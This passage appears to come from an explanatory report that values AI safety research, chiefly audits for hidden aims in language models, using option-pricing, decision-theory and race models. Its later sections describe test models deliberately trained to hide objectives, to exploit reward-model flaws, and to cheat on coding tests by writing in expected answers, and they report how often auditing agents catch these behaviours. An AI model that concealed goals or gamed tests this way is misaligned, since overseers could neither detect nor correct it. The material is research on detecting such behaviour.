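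The first row of the table shows that option reasoning can also count against starting. If nothing were lost by delay, waiting for news of the payoff would be worth more (0.041) than starting stage one now (0.031). Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) popularized this side of the theory. When spending is irreversible, the ability to postpone it has value, which a firm gives up by investing. But waiting helps only with questions that someone else will answer. McGrath and colleagues note that writers on real options have long distinguished uncertainty that outside events resolve from uncertainty that the firm resolves by its own work. A funder may have a reason to wait if it is unsure whether developers will need an audit, but if it is unsure whether anybody can build one, it has a reason to pay for stage one, since finding out requires doing the work.

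Extra uncertainty can make research less valuable. Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, studied research and development projects that managers can abandon or correct along the way. They argued that greater variability can reduce the value of this flexibility, for instance when managers learn the outcome only after making all their decisions. *On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects* (2005) used the same set-up and disputed some of these results. It measures the value of flexibility as how much more a project is worth under active management than under passive management. It finds that more uncertainty about technical development or market requirements makes flexibility more valuable in some cases and less valuable in others, while more variability in the market payoff raises either the value of the whole project or the value of the flexibility.

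In the running example, a requirement can reverse the usual effect. Suppose that the audit's detection rate will turn out to be either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal chance, instead of 0.6 for certain (illustrative numbers). A developer free to use either version would gain 0.11 from the weaker one and 0.31 from the stronger one, which averages 0.21 as before. Now suppose that a safety standard recognises only audits that catch at least half of misaligned models, and the developer uses only recognised audits. The weaker version becomes worthless, and the average gain falls to 0.155. If the team learns the detection rate only at the end of stage two, the value of the programme falls from 0.019 to 0.0025.

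### Research that adds a repair

Suppose research has produced a repair for hidden aims that costs 0.4 per model and fixes 80% of misaligned models (these numbers are again illustrative). After the repair, a misaligned model is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average, before subtracting the cost of the repair, compared with −5 if left untreated. If the developer repairs and releases every model, it gets 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.48, which is 0.08 more than it gets by releasing every model without the repair.

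With both the audit and the repair, the developer would release unflagged models as they are and repair the flagged ones. Repairing and releasing the flagged models, which are 15% of the total, adds 0.09 − 0.06 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.018 compared with shelving them. The table shows the gains at the usual prior and at a much higher one.

| What the developer has | Gain at a prior of 0.1 | Gain at a prior of 0.5 |
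|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Audit only | 0.21 | 0 |
| Repair and audit | 0.228 | 0.15 |

At a prior of 0.1, the separate gains sum to 0.29, but the two safeguards together are worth 0.228 because they avert many of the same losses. A funder who is sure that the audit will exist should value the repair at 0.018, less than a quarter of its value alone. The overlap matters less while both projects might still fail. If each had an independent 0.3 chance of success, the pair would have an expected value of 0.081, compared with 0.087 if the two were valued separately and summed.

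The opposite happens at a prior of 0.5. The audit alone has no value there, as the previous section showed, and the repair alone has a net gain of zero. But a model that has passed the audit is safe enough to be worth repairing, so with both, the developer can shelve flagged models and repair the rest, for a gain of 0.15. A funder who valued the projects separately would reject both. However, neither project has value unless the other also succeeds, and two independent projects with a 0.3 chance each would both succeed only 9% of the time.

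The order in which the developer uses the tools also affects their value. If the prior probability of misalignment is 0.1, repairing every model first would lower it to 0.02, and a flag from this audit would then no longer change the release decision. Trigeorgis, whom McGrath and colleagues quote, similarly observed that most real business projects contain several options at once, and that their combined value may differ from the sum of their separate values. A funder should therefore value plausible combinations of safeguards rather than add up the values of single projects.

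### Option pricing and decision trees

Some analysts go further and value research with the formulas that traders use for stock options. In *Much Ado About Options?* (1999), Smith, a decision analyst writing for his own profession, found much of this approach familiar, because decision analysts had included later decisions in their models since the 1960s. Advocates of real options were criticizing a cruder method, which considers only one future scenario and accounts for risk by raising the discount rate. Smith concluded that the fundamental difference between real options and decision analysis is how they value risky payoffs.

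Black, Scholes and Merton priced an option by finding a portfolio of shares and borrowing with the same payoffs. Suppose that a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 next year, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share next year for 105 will pay 15 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. An investor can get the same payoffs by buying half a share for 50, with 45 of that borrowed. If the price rises, the half share is worth 60, which leaves 15 after repaying the loan, and if the price falls, it is worth 45, which leaves nothing. This portfolio costs the investor 5, so the option must also cost 5. At any other price, a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and make a riskless profit. The option's price does not depend on the probability that the share will rise, so it is still 5 if an investor puts that probability at 0.6 and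 expects the option to pay 9 on average.

This argument can't be applied directly to a missing audit. No traded security rises when an interpretability method works or falls when a model turns out to be misaligned, so nobody can build the imitation. Much of the benefit also goes to people who trade nothing connected with the audit. The formulas need a volatility, and there is no record of market prices from which to estimate one. Angelis adds in *An option model for R&D valuation* that the Black-Scholes formula relies on assumptions about share prices that do not suit research, because changes in a project's value are not entirely random. A research team works to make its project more valuable, whereas holding a stock option gives no way to make the company more valuable.

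Smith warns decision analysts against dismissing option pricing altogether for this reason. He advises them to use market information for risks that investors can hedge and leave the other probabilities unadjusted. Where no relevant market exists, the analyst discounts the expected value at the risk-free rate. Smith and Nau (1995) gave this advice a formal basis in *Valuing Risky Projects*, showing that option pricing and decision analysis must give consistent results when applied correctly, and that analysts can combine them when investors can hedge only some risks. An oil field is the standard example. *Valuing Oil Properties* explains that a company can hedge the price of oil by trading futures, but can't plausibly hedge the rate at which a particular reservoir will produce.

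The alignment example has only risks of the second kind, so the method reduces to the tree that gave 0.019. The tree already includes the option to stop, so adding a premium from an option-pricing formula would count that option twice. Raising the discount rate because the research might fail would also count the risk of failure twice, since the success probability of 0.3 already includes it. The result is the research's value to a particular funder, given that funder's beliefs and willingness to judge by expected value, rather than a price at which anyone could sell the research.

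Real-options analysts and decision analysts can learn from each other. According to Smith, real-options analysts tend to follow one or two uncertain quantities through many decision points, while decision analysts model many uncertainties in detail but too often include only one decision, at the start. The calculation that gave 0.063 in the previous section also includes only that initial decision. *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* describes a combined method that Westinghouse's research centre tried on 13 very early projects and then extended to its whole portfolio. According to the paper, an options view can lead to radically different funding decisions from the standard present-value rule. Those decisions are not necessarily better, however, and the gain from an option depends on whether managers later use it.

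### Whether a funder can really stop

The programme is worth 0.019 only if the funder stops when stage one disappoints. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that firms developing new technology can count on stopping. The holder of a stock option watches a market price that she can't influence, and her contract has an expiry date. A research project usually has no such price or expiry date, and the team's own work changes its prospects. Adner and Levinthal call the first situation "wait and see" and the second "act and see". They think option reasoning suits well-specified investments, such as a foreign factory or a technology licence, better than the open-ended development of a new technology.

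Their main argument is that nobody can prove that a project has failed. A team that misses a technical milestone has shown only that it couldn't reach it with that much time and money. More of either might have been enough, or the technology might have served some other purpose. People in the organisation will also disagree about whether to stop. An executive with many projects loses little by dropping one, but the managers of that project know less about the alternatives and have their careers at stake. At one high-technology firm, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised as needing termination but repeatedly allowed to continue.

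Interpretability research has most of these features. A method that fails as an audit may still look useful for monitoring or repairs, and researchers can always try a slightly different technique next. The example assumes that an unpromising result in stage one makes success impossible, but in practice such a result would leave some chance of success.

A funder can stop without proof of failure. Stage two costs 0.06 and a working audit is worth 0.21, so the funder should stop whenever the remaining chance of success is below 0.06 / 0.21, or about 0.29. Stopping is hard because the funder and the team may disagree about that chance. A team that sincerely puts it at 0.3 would be right, on its own estimate, to ask for the money. If the funder gave in to such requests after more than about 53% of failed first stages, and all those projects then failed, the programme would not have been worth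 starting.

One answer is to fix the stopping rule in advance, for example by writing a milestone and a spending limit into the grant. Adner and Levinthal accept that milestones, strict deadlines and narrow mandates can make a project behave like an option, but they object that the organisation may then abandon useful discoveries that the team made while failing at its original task.

McGrath and colleagues object to rigid rules because a rule written at the start reflects what people knew then, and a team that learns something should be able to revise its criteria. They also think that the critics define options too narrowly, since a firm can change a project's scale or direction as well as abandon it. Yet they agree that excessive optimism is dangerous, and they list practices that make it easier to end a project, including regular reviews, public spending limits, minimum targets and having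 someone other than the person who started the project evaluate it. Venture capital agreements often contain explicit criteria of this sort. Their example is a corporate team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services. After McGrath advised the team, it redesigned the project as a series of small steps, and the company later closed the venture and turned the work into a complement to an existing business. This is a single case, told by the adviser, but the smaller commitment plausibly made it easier to change course.

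Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. The example can show how large the trade-off might be. Suppose that one failed first stage in five leaves the team with a new lead that is as good as a promising result would have been (an illustrative assumption). The funder might follow one of three policies:

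| Policy after a failed first stage | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| Always stop | 0.019 |
| Always continue | 0.002 |
| Continue only when there is a good lead | 0.031 |

Perfect judgement beats a rigid rule by 0.012. But a funder that recognised every good lead but mistook more than about four in ten dead ends for good leads would do better with the rigid rule. The dispute therefore depends partly on how well reviewers can tell a new lead from an excuse. The evidence on how well firms use their options is mixed. McGrath and colleagues cite a study of drug-company patents that found signs of option reasoning in how firms invested, and another, by Reuer and Leiblein, that found no reduction in downside risk from firms' international operations. Neither study concerned safety research. A cautious funder could pay for stage one alone, let the grant end automatically, and ask an independent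 reviewer to judge any new lead as a fresh proposal. The lead would then have to compete with other uses of the money, which reduces the advantage of having already started.

### Delaying a release to learn more

Environmental economists use a related idea called quasi-option value, introduced in 1974 by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For example, a government can learn more about a valley's ecology before deciding whether to dam it. In AI, publishing a model's weights would be such a commitment, because the developer can't recall the copies that other people have made.

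Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a working audit will be ready next month and that a month's delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05 whatever it decides afterwards. Releasing now is worth 0.40, waiting a month and deciding without the audit is worth 0.35, and waiting and using the audit is worth 0.56. The quasi-option value is what the developer gains by learning if it waits, which is 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21. The real-option value of waiting, in the sense Dixit and Pindyck made standard, compares waiting with committing now, and is 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16.

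Economists disagreed for some years about whether these two values are the same. Fisher argued in 2000 that they are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a postponement value unrelated to uncertainty. In the example, the postponement value is −0.05, the loss from delay. It accounts for the whole difference between the quasi-option value of 0.21 and the Dixit-Pindyck value of 0.16. If delay caused no loss, the two values would be equal. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, likewise describes quasi-option value as the value of learning given that the decision-maker has waited, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as a net value. A developer choosing when to release needs the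 net value. If the loss from delay were above 0.21, the developer should release immediately, although the quasi-option value would still be 0.21.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information for the whole decision, though one bounds the other. In the example, the prospect of the audit improves the whole decision by 0.16, because a developer with no audit to wait for would release at once and avoid the loss from delay. Hanemann also found that some of his conclusions change when the choice is a matter of degree, such as when the developer can first release the model to a small group of testers.

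Adding the quasi-option value of 0.21 to the audit's value in the release decision would count one benefit twice, because both come from the same flags. The 0.036 from staged funding is a separate gain that can be added, because it comes from money the funder saves by dropping research that has already failed.

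## Why a new safeguard might add little or do harm

In every calculation so far, a working audit has either improved the release decision or left it unchanged. This follows from a theorem about free information, which holds for a single developer that reads the audit correctly and judges the result by its own gains and losses. Sceptics of safety research argue that real developers misread their tools and that much of the loss falls on other people. If so, a new safeguard might be useless or make a bad outcome more likely.

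### Why free information should not hurt

In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves credits Savage and Good with proving that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates on it by the standard rule of probability. This holds for an audit because it lets the developer choose one action for flagged models and another for the rest, instead of a single action for every model. The developer can still take that single action after either result, so its choice given each result is at least as good, and so is the average over results. In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, the audit raises the developer's expected value from 0.4 to 0.61.

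*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, examines the proof's assumptions. Looking must not use up money, time or opportunities, or affect anything that an action's success depends on. The decision-maker must maximise expected utility and know in advance that it will update correctly.

Philosophers have found cases where these conditions fail. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader who is choosing a book learns the name of the villain in a crime novel and would no longer enjoy reading it. The information has changed the value of one of the options. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model until an audit stops flagging it, the audit has influenced the model it was meant to measure.

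Ahmed and Salow's own example is a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of these are even. A bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar then looks attractive, but it loses. If the hand is at an even position, the glance makes the losing bet on "odd" look attractive instead. An observer who never looked would have bought neither bet. The example works only if the observer can't tell exactly what evidence the glance provided, and some philosophers deny that this can happen. Ahmed and Salow claim only that the matter isn't obvious. An auditor with a vague impression of a network's internals might be in a similar position, which is a reason to want audits that end in a definite flag or no flag.

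The theorem also requires a precise prior. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible theories of how such people should decide. A developer that will say only that p is between 0.05 and 0.3 has imprecise beliefs.

### Trusting a bad audit

A more ordinary failure is believing that a tool works when it doesn't. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing that free information can hurt people who process it wrongly, for example by taking a signal at face value. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021) extends decision theory to cover such errors.

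Suppose a developer believes that its audit catches 90% of misaligned models, but it actually catches 10%. The audit also flags 10% of sound models, so a flag is no evidence that a model is misaligned. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Prior p | Value without the audit | What the developer expects with it | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.72 |

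If the prior probability of misalignment is 0.1, the developer would release the model without an audit. The bad audit lowers its expected payoff by 0.04, because it shelves some sound models and catches few misaligned ones. At a prior of 0.3, the developer would hold the model back without an audit, but releases it after a clean result. Of all the models it audits, 63% are sound and pass, while 27% are misaligned and pass, so its expected payoff is 0.63 × 1 − 0.27 × 5 = −0.72. The danger is greatest for a cautious developer, because false reassurance can only change the behaviour of someone who would otherwise have held back.

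The harm comes from overconfidence in the audit's detection rate, and a developer that doubted the rate enough would avoid it. At the prior of 0.3, a developer should release a model with a clean result only if it expects the audit to catch at least 58% of misaligned models. If it thought there was more than a 40% chance that the detection rate was 10% rather than the supposed 90%, it would ignore the audit and lose nothing.

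Researchers can check for this by training several models to have hidden aims and testing the audit on them, without telling the auditors which models these are. An audit that detects 10% of such models would catch at least three out of five less than 1% of the time, while one that detects 90% would do so more than 99% of the time. A few trials would therefore expose an error this large. But they would not reveal whether an audit that works on planted aims fails on aims that arise by accident, so the developer should trust the measured rate only as far as it thinks the test models resemble the real one.

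Even an accurate, well-understood audit can lead to worse decisions if people stop making other checks. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who receives free advice and then decides how much further investigation to pay for. In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
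| Mild | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Not treating a patient is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor spends 0.244 on tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, before subtracting that cost. An AI system then identifies every severe case with certainty. The doctor treats those patients and no longer finds the others worth testing, so her decisions are worth 0.3 on average, nearly 18% less. She is still better off because she saves the cost of testing, but her patients are worse off on average.

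This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the doctor's total payoff. It matters when one party pays for the checks and another suffers from a bad decision, as when a developer cuts its other safety tests because an audit came back clean. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of testing costs, decisions can't get worse in this way when there are only two possible states, such as sound and misaligned in the running example. A real developer may need to distinguish more states, for example a model that cheats on tests from one that is working toward a long-term hidden aim. Chen and colleagues also show that, wherever such harm is possible, there is a way to improve advice gradually that first makes decisions worse and then makes them better. A half-finished audit could therefore do harm that a finished one would not. The result is theoretical, but it suggests an easy practical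 step, which is to record whether other testing declines after the audit comes into use.

### When other people bear the loss

The developer in the running example bears the whole loss of 5 from releasing a misaligned model. Suppose instead that it bears only 1 and other people bear the rest. A flagged model has a 0.4 chance of being misaligned, so releasing it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 to the developer. The developer then releases flagged and unflagged models alike, so the audit is worth nothing. It would hold flagged models back only if its own loss were more than 1.5.

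At a higher prior, the same audit can be more valuable when the developer disregards harm to others. If p is 0.3 and the developer bears a loss of 1, it releases every model by default, and the average outcome is −0.8 when everyone's losses are counted. A flag raises the probability of misalignment to 0.72, which is enough to stop this developer, so the audit improves the average outcome to 0.03. A developer that bore the full loss would gain only 0.03 from the audit, because it would already be holding models back.

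The sceptic's case is strongest when the developer is neither careless nor fully responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of misalignment p is 0.4 and that the developer bears a loss of 2 if it releases a misaligned model. Without an audit, the developer holds the model back because it would lose 0.2 on average by releasing it. A clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 0.23, which is low enough for the developer to release the model but too high for everyone else. The developer therefore releases unflagged models and gains 0.22 on average. Counting everyone's losses, the total effect is 0.54 − 0.16 × 5 = −0.26. The audit leaves the world worse off even though it works as advertised and the developer reads it correctly.

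Liability can correct this by making the developer pay for more of the harm, but partial liability works only if it is large enough. At a prior of 0.1, the audit becomes useful once the developer's private loss exceeds 1.5. At a prior of 0.4, that loss must reach about 3.4 before the developer stops releasing models it should hold back. A funder that values an audit using society's losses should therefore first work out the developer's choice using the developer's losses, then add up the consequences for everyone.

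### Two states racing to deploy

Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. The probability that the system is aligned depends on the time τ spent on safety research:

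π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the speed at which research makes the system safer. Each additional year helps less than the one before. If λ is 0.4 a year, four years of research give a probability of about 0.8.

The first state to deploy pays a cost I. If the system is aligned, it wins a prize V, of which the other state gets a share S. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer a loss D. The payoffs are:

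- Deploying first: π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: πSV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, however large D is. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), a state prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I / π. But its expected value from deployment is positive only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

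With illustrative values of π = 0.8, I = 4 and D = 20, the region covers prizes from 5 to 10. At a prize of 8, going first is worth −1.6 and following is worth −4, so each state races to take the smaller loss. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 15 but leaves the lower limit at 5. A worse catastrophe would therefore give deployment a negative expected value over a wider range of prizes without making either state more willing to wait. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led to new rules.

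Tan's remedy is to make only the deploying state pay a liability of 2D, here 40, if the system proves misaligned. When both states' losses are counted, deployment at the original values is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 15. The liability raises a state's threshold for going first to the same 15, which restores the value of waiting. Guaranteeing the follower a third of the prize would have the same effect in this example.

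Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He or she therefore suggests that a deployer should deposit money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. This would need less money than the formula implies, because forfeiting 8 for certain deters as much as a 20% chance of forfeiting 40. It would also give an audit a new use as the certifiers' test. But the players in the model are sovereign states, and it is unclear who would collect from them.

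The result depends heavily on what a state expects its rival to do if it waits. In the example, both states get 0 if neither deploys, which is better than −1.6. If each trusted the other to wait, neither would have a reason to go first. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND report on the choice before a race begins, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Reliable monitoring would help states reach that outcome. Tan accepts that monitoring would let a leader take its time while its rival was far behind, but warns that a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

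With the same numbers, a safeguard can reduce the expected harm from a race or start a race that would not otherwise happen. Suppose research raises π from 0.8 to 0.9. At a prize of 8, the states race with or without the safeguard, and it improves their combined expected result from −5.6 to −0.8. But it also lowers the prize at which they start racing from 5 to about 4.4. At a prize of 4.7, they would wait without the safeguard but deploy with it, for a combined expected loss of about 3.8.

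### Taking more risk because the technology is safer

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. Every company learns of it, but the systems they deploy a few years later are as risky as before. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares the companies to investors who accept more risk for a higher return, and argues that competition can erase the whole benefit.

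A simple model illustrates when this happens. A developer chooses a capability level c, given available safety techniques of quality s. The probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−c/s). The developer gains c if there is no disaster and loses K if there is. Its best choice is c = s − K, or c = 0 if K is at least as large as s. The table shows the probability of disaster when research doubles s from 2 to 4.

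| Developer's own loss K | Before the research | After, with capability unchanged | After, with capability adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 39% |

A developer with nothing to lose takes on enough extra risk to cancel the entire safety improvement. One with something to lose more than cancels it, because fear was holding it back and it now has less to fear. The bottom row resembles a finding in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing over risky technologies. It finds that when the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, compensating risk-taking may weaken or reverse the effect of efforts to make those technologies safer. The developer gains in every row, so the harm falls on other people.

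Whether a laboratory offsets extra safety work depends on the order of moves as much as on its motives. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a game in which a laboratory fixes its capabilities and its baseline of safety work, and outsiders then add more safety work. The laboratory has no chance to respond, so all the extra work goes to reducing risk, as in the third column above. A laboratory can compensate only if it can see the improvement and adjust. An audit just before a release leaves little room for this, while a published technique gives every developer time to plan around it. *Notes on risk compensation* aims to set out the logic and does not claim that it applies to any particular field. None of these models measures how strongly AI developers compensate.

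A related argument concerns when to deploy a superintelligent system. Suppose humanity faces a background extinction rate r from other causes. An aligned system would end that danger for good, and a misaligned one would cause extinction. The chance of a good outcome from deploying at time t is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by π(t), the probability that the system is aligned. Waiting is worthwhile as long as π grows proportionally faster than r. If the probability of misalignment falls at a constant rate k, the best moment to deploy is when that probability reaches

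r / (r + k).

With r at 0.1% a year and k at 10% a year, humanity should accept a risk of about 1%. A government worried about its own survival may face a greater background danger, such as nuclear war. If it puts r at 1% a year, it will deploy at a risk of about 9%.

Spreading a safety technique could then backfire. Suppose the risk is 12%, and a newly published technique cuts it to 8%. The government deploys immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was near 1%. But on the model's assumptions, the government would have deployed within about three years anyway, at 9% risk. The technique therefore does harm only if something useful might have happened in those three years. If the alternative was an agreement to wait until the risk fell to 1%, the agreement would need a chance of success above roughly 23% for the technique to make extinction more likely overall,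 which is a demanding condition but not an absurd one.

Researchers could respond by giving a technique only to developers who have committed to limits on deployment, while publishing evidence of danger more widely. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that much technical safety work is valuable because it helps people agree on how large the risks are. Without that agreement, the actor that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead. On this view, safety work can be worth doing even if developers would cancel out a safeguard's benefit by taking more risk. This argument applies better to an audit that flags a dangerous model, which provides evidence of the risk, than to a repair, which mainly makes release more attractive.

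Withholding a safeguard from a rival could make its owner more reckless in a race. Tan shows that a state which believes its system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that this reason grows with D. In the earlier example, a state that puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 wants to go first for any prize above 2.5, compared with 5 when the two values are equal. Selective sharing makes most sense where fear of an accident would otherwise hold the recipient back, and least where both sides are already racing.

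### Capability gains and programmes that outlive their purpose

Safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that gets a model to do what its user wants makes the model easier to sell, and teaching a model human preferences may require improving its understanding of people. If failures on small tasks keep a product off the market, fixing them may bring forward its release, and would remove visible warnings without fixing the more serious failures that appear only later.

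A capability spillover can raise or lower expected value. For a developer that releases without an audit at a prior of 0.1, the change is 0.9 times the increase in B minus 0.1 times the increase in L, so the spillover does harm on balance only if L rises by more than nine times as much as B. Suppose a project's by-products raise B by 0.1 and L by 2 for one such developer (illustrative numbers). Expected value then falls by 0.11, which is more than the 0.063 that the audit research was worth. This fall may also occur when the research fails, because a team can learn how to make models more capable without producing a working audit.

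Spillovers of this size could reverse a funder's ranking of projects, but they count against a project only to the extent that nobody else would have made the same discovery. Companies have commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from embarrassing them, so outside funding for that work may add little safety and little capability. Companies have less reason to pay for theoretical work that would help every developer equally. A funder can also favour tools that only inspect a model over methods that make it easier to direct, and ask for a pre-publication review of any work that would help train a stronger model.

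Some people who accept that safety research might do harm still favour funding it because they think a research programme is easier to stop than to start. Adner and Levinthal's doubts about stopping count against this argument, especially if the only experts able to judge the work are those paid to do it. Failing to stop also matters more here, because a programme that should end may be doing damage as well as wasting money.

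Suppose, for illustration, that a programme could run for ten years, with a one-in-three chance of adding 0.06 in value each year and a two-in-three chance of reducing value by the same amount, and that the first year's work reveals which. A funder that always stopped a harmful programme after that year could expect to gain 0.16 by starting, but one that failed to stop it more than about 44% of the time shouldn't start. A fixed end date and a reviewer from outside the field would reduce that failure rate, but only if the funder decides in advance what would count as evidence of harm. The funder would have to look at what developers did with the results, such as whether they cut other tests or released models they would previously have held back, because a missed technical milestone wouldn't reveal harm.

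## How likely success is and how accurate audits are now

In the running example, the illustrative numbers are that the audit research succeeds with probability q = 0.3, and a working audit has a detection rate d of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.1. Since 2025, researchers have tried auditing tools on many models with known hidden behaviour, so a funder can check the assumed detection rate against some evidence. There is much less evidence on false alarms, and any estimate of q depends on what the funder counts as success.

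An audit might find a behaviour that researchers planted in a test model but miss misalignment that arose by accident in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. An audit that works on this year's models might also fail on next year's. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit has a 0.75 chance of working on test models. If it does, it has a 0.5 chance of also working on natural misalignment, and if it works on both, it has a 0.8 chance of still working on the model awaiting release. Multiplying these chances gives a q of 0.3. A funder who mistakenly used 0.75 for q would value the research at about 0.16 instead of 0.063.

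### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game that later tests have copied. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

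The game covered a single model. Human teams are also hard to assemble, and they can't play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues instead gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. More recently, researchers gave an agent a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes a network's internal activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the agent found the root cause of the audited model's behaviour without seeing that model's training data, something auditors with earlier tools had not managed.

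This is progress on one test model, but it provides little evidence about other models, especially because researchers may have developed their newer tools with the test model in mind.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide more cases. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. Each behaviour has four versions, which differ in whether the model learned it from documents or example conversations, and in how firmly the model resists admitting it.

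The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it in 13 configurations. In one, it could only chat with the target model, and in each of the other 12 it also had a different tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on every target model, for a total of 11,648 runs. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the investigator had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right.

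With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, then showed the investigator all the results. Two other tools built the same way reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

Five of the tools were interpretability tools, which read or alter the target's internal activity. On average they helped with only one of the four groups of models:

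| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to admitting it | Average change in success with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Lower | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Higher | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Higher | −3.8 points |

The group in the first row was the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. The group in the last row was the hardest, at 22.2%. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on that group.

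One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, it saw that features related to AI governance were active, asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. Two of the tools that only generate prompts did better, with 15 runs each. The team had used this model and 11 others to develop its tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work. All 12 models came from the less resistant groups, which include the only group where interpretability tools helped.

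The investigator often had useful evidence but still failed to guess correctly. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. In Guo and colleagues' toy audit, the simulated auditor also failed to make full use of the information available. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest now available. Repeating the audits with a stronger investigator might raise the success rates without any advance in interpretability.

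These averages combine very different success rates for different behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of three runs would find the behaviour 73% of the time. In practice, repeating an audit helps less than this, because a tool that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again. The tests also covered only 14 behaviours, so even with many runs, the results are an unreliable guide to how often the investigator would identify other behaviours.

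### The missing false-alarm rate

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark provides no false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues used the original Llama model as a baseline for how strongly the behaviours appear, but the success rates come only from the models with planted behaviours. The investigator also knew that there was a planted behaviour and had to make ten guesses, so it would have listed ten suspicions even for a sound model. If a developer counted such a list as a flag, the false-alarm rate f would be 1 and the audit would be worthless.

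The ten guesses also make the detection rate harder to estimate, because a generic guess such as "the model flatters users" will sometimes be right even if the investigator has learned nothing. But a developer can hold a model back without naming the behaviour correctly, so an auditor that only had to notice that something was wrong might do better than 58%. The success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the detection rate that matters for the release decision.

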